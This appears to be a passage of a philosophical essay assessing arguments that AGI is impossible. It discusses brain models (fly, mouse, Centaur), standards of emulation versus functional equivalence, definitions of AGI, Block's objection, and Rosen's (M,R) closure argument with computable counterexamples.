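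Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The brain model steers the body through a handful of output neurons, while a real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain. The engineers chose by hand how strongly each output affects movement. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, produce the walking, and visual input has little influence on what the virtual fly does. Hunger, learning and hormones are largely missing. Eon Systems warns against treating the result as proof that wiring alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour.

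The simulation also leaves out the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a map, published in June 2026, of the fly's entire nervous system and its links to the body. The map suggests that local circuits coordinate much of the fly's behaviour. The embodied fly is therefore weaker evidence than the two models inside it. Those models make accurate predictions about a typical fly, but only for feeding, grooming and the detection of motion, so they do not refute B2. They do not count against B3 either, because a simple model can predict a few responses of a complex system.

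### The mouse's visual cortex

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice watching videos. They trained a neural network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice. For each new mouse, they kept the network's core fixed and fitted only the parts specific to that animal, such as where its eyes point and what each neuron responds to.

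They scored the network by the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by the correlation a perfect model could reach given the noise. With less than 30 minutes of recordings from a new mouse, the median neuron's score passed 0.65. Networks trained on one mouse alone needed more than an hour to reach that score. Squaring 0.65 gives 0.42, so for a typical neuron the network captured roughly two-fifths of the variation that a perfect model could have explained.

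The researchers then showed the mice kinds of image the network had not been trained on, including still photographs, flashing dots and drifting striped patches. Given only 16 minutes of a new mouse's responses to ordinary video, the network scored above 0.55 on the striped patches. It typically predicted a neuron's preferred line angle to within 4 degrees when that preference was strong.

This model predicts the activity of individual neurons in individual mice, even after a real distribution shift, which counts against the broad claim that brains resist mathematical modelling. However, it covers only parts of the visual system in mice that watched a screen with their heads held still. Some of what counts as noise in the score may be the influence of the rest of the brain, which Landgrebe and Smith would call context. The result does not affect B2 or B3.

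### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a language model that predicts human choices. The researchers wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. In a typical experiment, a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and learns from the winnings which one pays better. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the instructions and the same person's earlier choices. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a set of added weights, amounting to 0.15 per cent of the total.

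Binz and colleagues kept a tenth of the participants out of training, and also tested Centaur on experiments that differed from those it was trained on. The table gives the typical probability each model assigned to the choice a person actually made, converted from the average logarithmic scores in their paper. The last column is for models that psychologists designed for particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychologists' model |
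|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 19% | 15% | none available |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the psychologists' models. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that researchers usually fit such models to each participant separately, but this comparison used one set of parameters for everyone. Centaur adapts to an individual only through that person's earlier choices, since the data don't include details such as age and personality. The participants were also mostly from Western, educated and rich populations.

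Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to find an explicit model. In one experiment, people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. Another language model generated the hypothesis that people count the good ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The researchers examined the choices that Centaur predicted well but this rule did not, and found that people sometimes followed a reliable expert against the majority. A weighted average of the two strategies fitted the choices as well as Centaur did. In this small case, a short formula described a pattern in human behaviour that researchers had first captured with an implicit model.

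### What Centaur's critics found

A model can predict a person's next choice well and still behave unlike a person when it runs by itself. Suppose one slot machine is better for 50 rounds and the other is better for the next 50, and a participant switches once, soon after the change. A model that always predicts a repeat of the participant's last choice will be wrong about only one choice after the first, but it will never switch machines when it runs by itself.

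Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on such a task, using choices generated by a simple learning model rather than by people. Centaur predicted these choices well, but when it played by itself it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs it never switched. They also tested it on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. Participants in this test work out a hidden sorting rule and notice when it changes. A specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did, and Centaur made far more errors than people when it took the test itself.

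The two groups seem to disagree about a third task, in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues let Centaur play by itself and found that it won about as much as people did and had a similar tendency to explore. Namazova and colleagues found that it did not reproduce people's increased exploration when more choices were left, or their improvement over the remaining choices. Players can win similar totals despite such differences, so the second test is more demanding.

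Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the instructions at all. On the four tasks where it did best, they either deleted the instructions or told it always to answer "J". It still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models on all four. When they deleted everything except the list of past choices, it still beat those models on two. Its predictions were best with the full text, so it does use some of the context, but Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* quotes an outside commentator, Burr, who thinks Liu and Ding have shifted the burden of proof without refuting the wider research programme.

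This counts against Centaur as a theory of the mind, but it gives Landgrebe and Smith's argument little support. If a list of someone's past choices is enough to predict the next one fairly well, then human behaviour in these tasks contains regularities that a network can learn. The failures when rules change support their argument more, because they say machines cannot adapt to new circumstances.

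Other critics object that matching behaviour does not reveal how the mind works. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it offers no mechanism. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that sceptics also point out that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman speed. These are good reasons to deny that Centaur emulates a person, but they would not be faults in an AGI, which may exceed human abilities under the book's definition.

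Centaur's simulated choices can still be useful. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of choice from experiments on Centaur instead of people. The researchers tested the theories on ten human experiments and found that such theories can generalise to people.

Centaur models behaviour only in experiments that can be written out as text, usually with a few permitted answers. It predicts the behaviour of people who were not in its training data, which counts against the claim that nobody can sample human behaviour adequately, at least within this narrow range. Conversation and practical life are much more open, so these results do not refute B2, and they have no bearing on B3.

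### What whole-brain emulation still lacks

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the system's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. By this standard, Centaur is a simulation. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, the model would probably invent one, while an emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that there was none.

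Recording neural activity is the hardest part of brain emulation. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron detail. The record is about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about 1 per cent in mice. The usual optical methods are also too slow to catch every spike, and most recordings last minutes or hours.

Wiring maps are advancing faster, because researchers can take as long as they need over dead tissue. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Even at $100 each, reconstructing the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The largest human sample so far is a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

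Computing power is less of an obstacle. A mouse brain made of simple model neurons needs one or two terabytes of memory, several times what a single leading AI chip holds. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would need several thousand chips. Large data centres already have that many, although moving data between the chips fast enough is difficult. Landgrebe and Smith are therefore right that faster hardware would not solve the problem.

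Landgrebe and Smith are also right that nobody is close to emulating a crow's brain, which has more than a billion neurons, roughly 10,000 times as many as a fruit fly's. Whether a machine needs such an emulation to match a crow's abilities is a separate question, which belongs to A2.

Nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation requires. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to find out in worms, zebrafish and flies, where researchers can hope to measure wiring, activity and chemistry in the same animal. They would then use the results to infer how neurons in larger brains behave from their structure, since recording every neuron in a mammalian brain will probably remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. If that inference fails, limits on what people can measure in living tissue, rather than any limit in mathematics, may prevent a full model of a human brain for a very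 long time.

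## Choosing the standard of success: full emulation or equal performance

Premise A2 is that engineers can build human-level technology only by emulating the human neurocognitive system in software. If A2 is false, someone might still build an AGI in another way, even if the brain is as complex and as hard to model as Landgrebe and Smith say.

Full emulation means reproducing a system's inner processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Functional equivalence means matching what the system can achieve, by any inner process. A pocket calculator is functionally equivalent to a bookkeeper when it adds a column of figures, though nothing in it resembles the bookkeeper's brain. A2 seems to mean that general intelligence, unlike addition, cannot be matched without full emulation.

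### What the book means by emulation

The book defines its terms on page 114, in passages that Rapaport quotes. It describes a simulation as a model of some process that "imitates the unfolding of the process over time", so that someone who enters data about the starting state can infer the final state. It defines an emulation as "the imitation of the behaviour of an entity by means of another entity", with the aim of mimicking behaviour. This definition of emulation doesn't mention inner processes at all. (Zanichelli and colleagues, in their report on brain emulation, use the two words almost the other way round.)

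The book's definition of a good enough model, which Simon quotes in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, is also fairly relaxed. A synoptic model is one that people can use to engineer a system or emulate its behaviour. It is adequate "relative to some set of specified requirements" if the resulting artefact or emulation meets them all. An adequate model may be almost exact, or only approximate if its errors don't matter for those requirements. For example, a street map is adequate for driving a taxi but not for laying a gas pipe.

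B2 therefore has no definite meaning until someone states the requirements. In the book, an AGI must cope with the human world about as well as people do. B2 then means that no model of the brain is good enough to make a machine cope that well, which is close to C. A supporter of B2 would have to show this without assuming that machines can't cope.

Rapaport puts the possible standards on a scale. At one end, which he calls simulation, a machine only has to give the same outputs as a person for the same inputs. At the other, which he calls emulation, it has to follow the same procedure, perhaps even storing its data in the same form. Suppose a clerk sorts 100 patient files by repeatedly searching the pile for the earliest remaining date, which takes 99 + 98 + … + 1 = 4,950 comparisons. A program that keeps halving the piles until each holds one file, then merges them back in pairs in date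 order, needs fewer than 600. The program simulates the clerk because it produces the same sorted pile, but it doesn't emulate her because it uses a different procedure.

Rapaport thinks the book's "emulation" lies towards the copying end, but mimicking behaviour is compatible with any point on the scale. If emulation means copying the procedure, defending A2 requires an argument that no other procedure would work. Rapaport compares the book's reasoning to saying that the only way to the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough. If emulation means mimicking behaviour, A2 is easier to believe but still sets too high a standard. The triage program that corrected some of the nurse's mistakes, for example, did her job better because it did not always mimic her.

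A judge has at least four standards to choose from.

| Standard | What would meet it in a hospital | Reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of one person | A machine that makes the decisions Ruth, the present administrator, would have made | It matters to people who hope to live on as software |
| A new member of the same type | A machine that thinks as people do, without being anyone in particular | Human brains are the one undisputed case of human-level intelligence |
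| Equal performance across tasks | A machine that does as well as Ruth in tests of budgeting, scheduling and negotiation | Testers can measure it |
| Equal performance in open environments | A machine that runs the hospital for ten years about as well as Ruth, whatever happens | It is what the hospital needs, and it fits the second half of the book's definition of AGI |

### One hurricane and hurricanes in general

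Philosophers call an individual thing a token and the kind it belongs to a type. Hurricane Katrina was a token of the type *hurricane*. Simon argues that the case for B2 is strongest against token-level emulation, which would reproduce one particular system. But an AGI, Simon argues, needs only type-level emulation, which would produce a new system of the same kind.

Simon grants, for the sake of argument, that brains are like hurricanes, which forecasters can model in general without knowing which houses a particular one will hit. If someone faces a hard choice with little to go on, perhaps no model can predict with certainty what that person will choose. But a machine that chose differently could be just as intelligent, as could another person.

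Token-level emulation is also out of reach for systems that Landgrebe and Smith don't consider complex. As Simon points out, nobody can replicate a large artificial neural network without knowing its exact weights, because one slightly stronger connection may change a few decisions and, through them, the network's later behaviour. Being unable to copy a system exactly is therefore weak evidence that it has some special kind of complexity.

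If the standard is a copy of one person, B2 is very plausible, but A2 is false, since even Ruth's most capable colleague would fail the test. Simon adds that an imperfect copy wouldn't refute the hope of living on as software, because people survive a good deal of change. A new member of the type is a more reasonable target. Rapaport credits his colleague Stuart C. Shapiro with the observation that human-level intelligence covers a range, and an AGI only has to fall within it. Landgrebe and Smith remarked in 2024 that people can certainly create intelligence without mathematics, by having children. The remark was partly a joke, but a child is a new member of the type rather than a copy of anyone, and the parents needed no model. Landgrebe and Smith therefore have to claim that engineers, unlike parents, need a model.

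Even type-level emulation may be more than an AGI requires. Simon draws an analogy with the SP-1200, a drum machine and sampler popular with hip-hop producers from the late 1980s. It places beats on a fixed grid, so it can't reproduce all the tiny variations in a human drummer's timing. Simon argues that the results are still plainly music, even if they are a different kind of music. A critic who denies this because the machine doesn't perfectly reproduce the sound of a human drummer would have to show that the missing variations are what makes something music. Likewise, A2 needs evidence that whatever is peculiar to human brains is essential to human-level intelligence. Simon accepts that the analogy doesn't prove that a computer can have the essential features.

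Landgrebe and Smith came nearest to an answer in 2024, when they discussed another of Simon's examples, the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by simple rules. The resulting patterns are so intricate that people usually have to run the program to see what happens. Landgrebe and Smith said that such a program, like a neural network, can produce output that resembles a complex system's without being one. This may well be correct, but their own definition of emulation requires only that a machine mimic behaviour, not that it be a complex system.

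### The coping argument

The fourth standard in the table concerns the world a machine has to deal with, as does the argument from coping. Simon's reconstruction of that argument, slightly shortened, is as follows.

1. Some complex systems have no adequate and synoptic computational model.
2. People cope.
3. If human brains are computers, people cope only if they have adequate and synoptic models of some such systems around them.
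4. Therefore human brains are not computers.

Simon's point about hurricane forecasts is one case of a general dilemma about the word "cope". If it means doing as well as someone who had such models, premise 2 is false, because people lose their savings on shares, elect con-men and offend their friends by accident. If it means doing as well as people actually do, premise 2 is true, but premise 3 loses its support, because people mostly get by on rough rules, which computers can follow too.

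One of his examples is packing for a trip a month away. Nobody can forecast the weather that far ahead, so the traveller takes both sun lotion and an umbrella. If getting soaked is ten times as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing, the umbrella is worth packing when the chance of rain is above 10 per cent. Climate records showing rain on three days in ten are enough to justify packing it, although they can't predict the weather at 3 p.m. on the 14th. By the book's definition, the records are an adequate model for packing.

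In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith replied that the book contains no argument like this one, and agreed that such an argument has the flaw Simon describes. (They also called premise 1 false, which must be a slip, since it is their own view.) One reason they gave for disowning the argument was that people, unlike other animals, have no environmental niche, because human intelligence can deal with any subject, place or time. But the argument requires only that people have to deal with complex systems, and in the same reply Landgrebe and Smith say that people evolved to cope with such surroundings.

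Landgrebe and Smith do make an argument about coping, but its conclusion is about machines instead of brains. In 2021 they wrote that an artificial agent with human-level intelligence would have to cope with an environment produced by interacting complex systems, and that nobody can model those interactions, whether by hand or by training. Rapaport quotes a similar statement from page 60 of the book. Landgrebe and Smith can fairly disown Simon's wording, but his dilemma still applies to their version because it also depends on how well the machine must cope.

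Landgrebe and Smith's main illustration in 2021 was a self-driving car, which might meet a low-flying flock of birds while a child chases a ball into the road, or a confused pedestrian in thick fog. A human driver can't predict the pedestrian either, but one who can see 12 metres ahead can keep to 20 miles an hour, the speed at which the British Highway Code gives a stopping distance of 12 metres. That rule protects anyone standing in the road, and a car can follow it without a model of pedestrians. Some accidents will still happen, as they do with human drivers.

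Equal performance in open environments is the fairest standard for testing the argument. It includes unfamiliar situations, as Landgrebe and Smith rightly insist, and allows a machine to fail as often as people ordinarily do. Under this standard, the coping argument doesn't give A2 the support it needs, because people can't predict the environment either.

### Perfection and novelty

Rapaport reads the book as requiring a perfect emulation of the human mind. Landgrebe and Smith replied that no such premise plays any role in their argument, and that Rapaport's essay uses some form of the word "perfect" 33 times. Their definition of an adequate model supports them, since it expressly allows approximations.

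In other passages, Landgrebe and Smith set a higher standard. They write that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for an AGI meant to replace people in complex tasks in natural environments (p. 159), but people routinely rely on inexact predictions when they do such tasks. They also write that understanding how mind and body are related would require knowledge of individual human beings, not just of general types (p. 36). Rapaport suspects that this commits them to copying a particular person, but the passage is about explaining the mind, which may not be necessary for building an AGI. So they do not demand perfection, though in places they demand more accuracy than people have.

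In their 2024 reply, Landgrebe and Smith add that nobody has any idea how to emulate even a parrot's way of handling a new situation, "at any level of exactness". This claim is hard to reconcile with their acceptance of partial emulations elsewhere. They also introduce another standard, from the German philosopher Max Scheler. In his definition, an organism behaves intelligently when it responds suitably to a situation that is new to both it and its species, and does so suddenly, without trial and error and independently of its earlier attempts at the problem. Landgrebe and Smith's examples include looking after young children in a playground and silencing a heckler with a witty reply.

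In 2021 Landgrebe and Smith used Rodney Brooks's definition, under which a creature is intelligent if it can move around in changing surroundings and sense them well enough to survive and reproduce. An ant that finds food by trial and error meets this definition but not Scheler's, which excludes the influence of earlier attempts. In Simon's summary, the book also divides human intelligence into a "primal" part, the ability to adapt to new situations, and an "objectifying" part, which includes reasoning, planning and learning from experience. Learning from experience is hard to reconcile with Scheler's definition.

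Sudden solutions may also depend on more preparation than they seem to. In 1945 the psychologist Herbert Birch tested whether young chimpanzees could use a stick to rake in food that was out of reach. Most failed. After three days of playing with sticks, all of them solved the problem quickly. They had learned something about sticks without practising raking in food. A trained network may similarly learn something useful from tasks unlike the one it later faces.

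A machine might also try out a thousand plans internally before it acts. This breaks Scheler's rule against trial and error only if a person also breaks it by weighing several routes before setting off. Landgrebe and Smith accept that AlphaGo is more capable at Go than people are, but deny that it is more intelligent, because it can't solve new kinds of problem. That distinction is reasonable, but a machine that copes about as well as people do also meets their definition of AGI, so a capable enough machine would refute C even if it failed Scheler's test.

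### Definitions that look only at performance

Several current definitions of AGI set no requirements for how a machine works. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* quotes the one in OpenAI's charter, which refers to highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is stricter than the book's because it requires machines to do better than people, but looser because it covers only most work.

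In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains, Morris and her colleagues rate performance separately from generality and treat autonomy as a third dimension. The levels run from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". A competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and an expert one matches the top tenth. The proposal describes what future tests should be like but doesn't supply a complete set. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on it with a framework for comparing machines with people across cognitive abilities.

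Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), require a machine to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapt tests that psychologists use on people and score ten broad abilities, each worth 10 per cent. Only 100 per cent counts as AGI, so a machine that excels at mathematics but can't form lasting memories doesn't qualify. But a machine could get full marks on tests that last minutes or hours and still be unable to run a hospital for ten years.

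If equal performance across a list of tasks is enough, there is almost no reason to accept A2, because the machine's inner process doesn't count towards its score. Landgrebe and Smith's best reply is to reject this standard, arguing that a fixed list leaves out the novelty of human life, which brings them back to open environments.

In February 2026 *Nature* published an essay by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued that language models already have human-level intelligence. As Johnson reports for the University of California, they require breadth across many fields and real depth within them. They don't require perfection, mastery of everything, a human-like design or a body. On the last point they mention Stephen Hawking, who worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. If their standard is right and the models meet it, C and A2 are both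 already false, since nobody built those models by emulating a brain.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Nature* and then at greater length. Their *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* makes two separate objections. The first is that AGI originally meant robust competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, which good test results don't establish. Better tests could meet this objection. The second is that similar outputs can come from very different processes. When people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, they often reached the same verdicts, but people became more cautious when the evidence was thin, while the models tended to stay confident. This is a good example, but excessive confidence is itself a kind of behaviour, so a wider test of performance would detect it.

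Vannacci (2026), in the *Nature* letter *AI and the human mind*, argues that the statistical prediction of text is enough to explain what language models do, so there is no need to credit them with intelligence. Vannacci doesn't think AGI is impossible in principle, but would want evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour. No computer program could ever provide such evidence, because its mechanism always accounts for what it does. The same might be true of people if neuroscientists could fully explain how the brain works.

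### Block's objection

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block gave the classic argument that matching behaviour is not enough for intelligence. He imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of limited length. Its programmers have stored every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side makes sense. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything typed so far and replies with the next line. It would converse as sensibly as a person, yet Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

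Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would need about 10³⁰ stored replies to handle a judge who makes ten remarks and has 1,000 to choose from each time. Block needed the machine only to be logically possible, because he was arguing against the idea that intelligence is nothing more than the ability to behave in certain ways. We can learn little from his example about trained networks, which are far too small to contain such a list of replies. For instance, the network that learned to add 100-digit numbers can't have stored the answers.

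Block's objection also differs from C. He supposes that a machine has matched human conversation and denies that this makes it intelligent, whereas C denies that a machine could ever match people. Someone can accept Block's conclusion and still expect machines to do every job that people do, or expect that a machine with the right inner processes would be intelligent.

Landgrebe and Smith could adopt Block's standard by dropping the second half of their definition, so that only real intelligence counted. C would then be easier to defend against evidence of how well machines perform. But it would no longer rule out a machine that ran the hospital or ruled the world without being intelligent in Block's sense.

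## Judging the arguments from biology that life cannot be computed

Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody can obtain a good enough model of a brain, but they do not say that its workings would be uncomputable even if someone knew them. Several theoretical biologists make that stronger claim about life or cognition. If they are right, no program fully captures an organism, so no measurement or learning method could produce one. B2 would then be true of organisms whatever people found out about them. C would still depend on A2, since a machine might do what an organism does by some other process.

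### Rosen's closed loop

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen (1934–1998) argued, most fully in *Life Itself* (1991), that organisms differ from machines because they make their own working parts. A cell makes the enzymes (proteins that speed up reactions) it uses to turn food into new molecules, whereas a car does not make the engine that turns its petrol into motion.

Rosen borrowed two terms from Aristotle. A thing's material cause is what it was made from, and its efficient cause is whatever did the making. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, write his model of an organism as three equations:

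B = f(A)

f = Φ(B)

Φ = B(f)

Here the metabolism, f, turns food, A, into the cell's products, B. Enzymes wear out, so a repair process, Φ, makes new f from B. But Φ wears out as well and needs a maker of its own. Adding another component for that job would raise the same question about the new component, and so on without end. Rosen avoided the regress by letting B, or some of the products in it, make Φ from f. If an arrow means "makes", the system is a loop:

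f → B → Φ → f

Rosen called such a loop "closed to efficient causation" and the whole arrangement a metabolism-repair system, or (M,R) system. The loop is closed only in that it produces everything that makes its parts. Jaeger and colleagues stress in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024) that the system must still take in energy from outside to keep replacing its parts.

*A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System* (2010) gives a chemical example. Three ingredients, S, T and U, come from outside and combine in three reactions.

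| Reaction | Molecule that speeds it up |
|---|---|
| S + T → ST | STU |
| ST + U → STU | SU |
| S + U → SU | STU |

STU and SU both decay, but each helps to make the other, so the system produces every catalyst it uses. STU has two functions in this system.

Rosen's central theorem is that a system closed in this way is not a machine and has no complete computable model. His former student A. H. Louie defended the theorem in 2007.

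### Whether the proof works

Rosen assumed that the closed system is a machine and tried to derive a contradiction. He held that in a machine, a separate part does each job. In the chemical example, STU would then need one part to make ST and another to make SU. But SU makes STU, so SU would have to make both parts and would need a separate part for each. Those two parts of SU would each need a maker, so STU would have to split again, and the loop would never close.

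In *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life* (2006), Chu and Ho attack the assumption that every job has its own part. They imagine a computer built inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state by fixed rules, with a blank grid beside it. If someone moves the computer to the blank grid, a cell in the first grid that took part in the computation no longer does, although it is the same cell following the same rules. Its job depended on the cells around it. So ordinary machines break Rosen's rule too, and the rule cannot separate them from organisms.

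This is a good objection, but a second one is weaker. Rosen's proof requires that taking a description apart always be the reverse of putting descriptions together. Chu and Ho (2007), in *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, prove that this is false for any finite system with more than three states. But they define putting two systems together as pooling their separate states, which would give two dice 12 states, though a pair of dice can land in 36 ways. A defender of Rosen could reasonably reject that definition. Chu and Ho conclude only that Rosen's theorem is unproven and might still be true.

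Louie declared Chu and Ho's first argument "null and void", partly because no example can contradict a proven theorem. In *The Localization Hypothesis and Machines* (2007), Chu and Ho answer that a genuine counterexample would show that the proof was wrong, and that they had used Rosen's own example of a machine. Louie also accused them of misdefining "mechanism", Rosen's term for the class of systems that includes machines. They had counted every system with a certain property as a mechanism, but Rosen had said only that every mechanism has the property. They reply, correctly, that their argument uses only Rosen's claim.

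Siekmann (2017), in *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity*, raises a more basic doubt by showing that closure is an extra assumption. Rosen thought it followed from the way he had constructed his systems. Siekmann would test it as a hypothesis about organisms. These criticisms of Rosen don't show that organisms are machines, and Simeonov (2010), in *Integral Biomathics*, declines to assume that they are, whatever the faults of Rosen's proof.

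### Programs that close the loop

The three equations are surprisingly easy to satisfy on a computer. In the programming language Python, one line is enough:

`def f(x): return f`

A program can ignore its input and return itself. If f, B and Φ are all this program, then f(A) = B, Φ(B) = f and B(f) = Φ are all true. Nobody would call this program alive, but it satisfies the equations, so the equations alone cannot make a system uncomputable.

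Mossio and colleagues had already reached this conclusion by a more general route. They used the lambda calculus, a notation in which any expression can serve as a function, an input or a result. It can express exactly what a Turing machine can compute. Writing fA for "f applied to A" and combining the three equations gives

f = ((fA)f)(fA)

The equation can be solved even though f also appears on the right side, which makes it look circular. The lambda calculus has an operator, Y, that solves all equations of this kind, because YG = G(YG) for every G. If G is the rule "take x and return ((xA)x)(xA)", then f = YG is a solution, and B and Φ follow from it.

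This solution is also rather empty, because f begins by running itself again and so never returns a result. Mossio and colleagues offer it only as proof that solutions exist. They say there are an unlimited number of more complex ones, some of which may prove biologically meaningful.

*Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra* (Gatherer and Galpin, 2013) reports two replies from Rosen's defenders. María Luz Cárdenas and colleagues objected in 2010 that the solution does not distinguish B, all the cell's products, from the few products that act as catalysts. They also pointed out that Rosen counted a process as computable only if a program for it stops after finitely many steps. That is not the usual definition, and it is a poor one for this purpose, because some programs, such as one that runs a set of traffic lights, should never stop, yet reach each result in finitely many steps.

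Another defence was that Rosen's loop is impredicative, meaning that it defines something in terms of a collection that includes that thing. Mossio and colleagues deny that the loop is impredicative, and add that computer scientists use impredicative definitions in fully computable systems. Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey, who had used this defence, accepted in 2008 that impredicative definitions can be computable.

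Gatherer and Galpin simulated the loop as a set of chemical reactions, with 1,000 molecules of A always available. With rates chosen to balance, the simulation settled at about 495 molecules of B, 286 of f and 577 of Φ. When they raised the decay rate of f from 0.05 to 0.07, production could not keep up with losses. At other settings, the outcome depended on chance, and one random run died at time 500 although a calculation of the average course reached a steady state. They also simulated the system of S, T and U, which sometimes died early, while its molecules were few, but was likely to continue indefinitely once they were numerous.

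### What Rosen's defenders mean by a model

Rosen's followers accept that such programs run, but call them simulations instead of models. In their usage, a simulation only has to reproduce what a system does, and may be excellent for prediction, while a model must also have the same pattern of causes. In a Turing machine, the reading head carries out every step, and no program running on the machine produces the head. So even if three programs write one another in a circle, the head that runs them is outside the circle.

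*Genealogies of organizational closure* sides with Rosen against the mathematician John von Neumann, who designed a self-reproducing machine in the 1940s. The machine's central part is a "universal constructor", which can build any machine from a description, including another copy of itself. According to the paper, Rosen showed that the design is a logically inconsistent model of life because it confuses makers with materials. In 1995, however, Umberto Pesavento published a slightly modified version that ran on a computer and copied itself, so the design works as a program even if it falls short as a model of life. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas drew the opposite conclusion from von Neumann's work, arguing that life is computational.

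The distinction between models and simulations protects Rosen's theorem but makes it nearly irrelevant to C. Landgrebe and Smith define emulation as imitating behaviour, and the second half of their definition of AGI requires only that it cope with the world, so a simulation could do both. Louie himself, in a passage that Chu and Ho quote, insisted that Rosen had called life noncomputable but had not called artificial life impossible.

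Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, draw a similar distinction to argue about consciousness. They hold that computation is a description that observers apply to a physical system, and that consciousness depends on the system's own organisation and metabolism. They point out that a computer that correctly forecasts a storm does not contain a storm. They may be right about consciousness, and they leave open whether people could create it artificially in a suitable physical system. But a computer's decisions can have real effects even if the storms it forecasts are only simulated. For example, software running a hospital can send a plumber to a flooded basement.

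### Possibilities that nobody can list

Mossio and colleagues suggest that life might still be uncomputable for reasons other than closure. The mathematician Giuseppe Longo, one of those colleagues, developed a different argument with Maël Montévil and Stuart Kauffman in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012).

A physicist first chooses a phase space, such as the possible positions and velocities of the planets, and then uses laws to determine how the system moves through it. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman argue that biologists cannot do this for evolution, because the variables that matter include organs and their functions, and evolution keeps creating new ones. They conclude that no law entails what evolution will produce.

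Their main example is the swim bladder, a sac of gas that lets a fish stay at one depth without effort. They say it evolved from the lungs of early fish. Before then, controlling depth was not a function of lungs, and nobody could have put it on a list of variables. The bladder also created a new place to live, which a worm or a bacterium might later occupy. Natural selection favoured the bladder because it helped fish, not because it could house worms. The bladder made the worm's way of life possible but did not cause it, a relation they call "enablement".

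Longo and his co-authors make the same point about tools. A person can use a screwdriver to turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, after tying it to a stick, spear a fish. They say that such uses are indefinite in number and have no natural order, and that no algorithm can list them all.

In 2022 Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Kauffman applied this argument to AGI in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. They use "affordances" to mean the opportunities and obstacles that things present to an agent with a goal. They argue that general intelligence requires an agent to find and use new affordances, as organisms can. Because nobody can list these in advance, they conclude that no algorithm can deal with them and that AGI is not achievable within the present algorithmic approach to AI.

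### From "cannot be listed" to "cannot be computed"

Roli and his co-authors are right that nobody can write a complete list of the uses of a screwdriver, but it doesn't follow that no algorithm can produce one. A simple program can print every possible text in order of length, so it will eventually print every use that anyone could describe. The hard part is recognising those uses among the nonsense, since 26 letters and a space already allow about 4 × 10⁷¹ texts of 50 characters.

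An AGI would only have to do what people do, which is find new uses for things when new circumstances arise. Someone could object that the words on a list of uses would be useless without the right concepts, since a list printed in 1800 would have included "prop up a phone" but no reader could have understood it. That is true, but nobody in 1800 could have used a screwdriver to prop up a phone either.

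Roli and his co-authors do not prove that recognising good uses is uncomputable. Even if someone did, machines might still recognise many of them, just as it is easy to tell whether many particular programs halt, although no algorithm can do so for every program.

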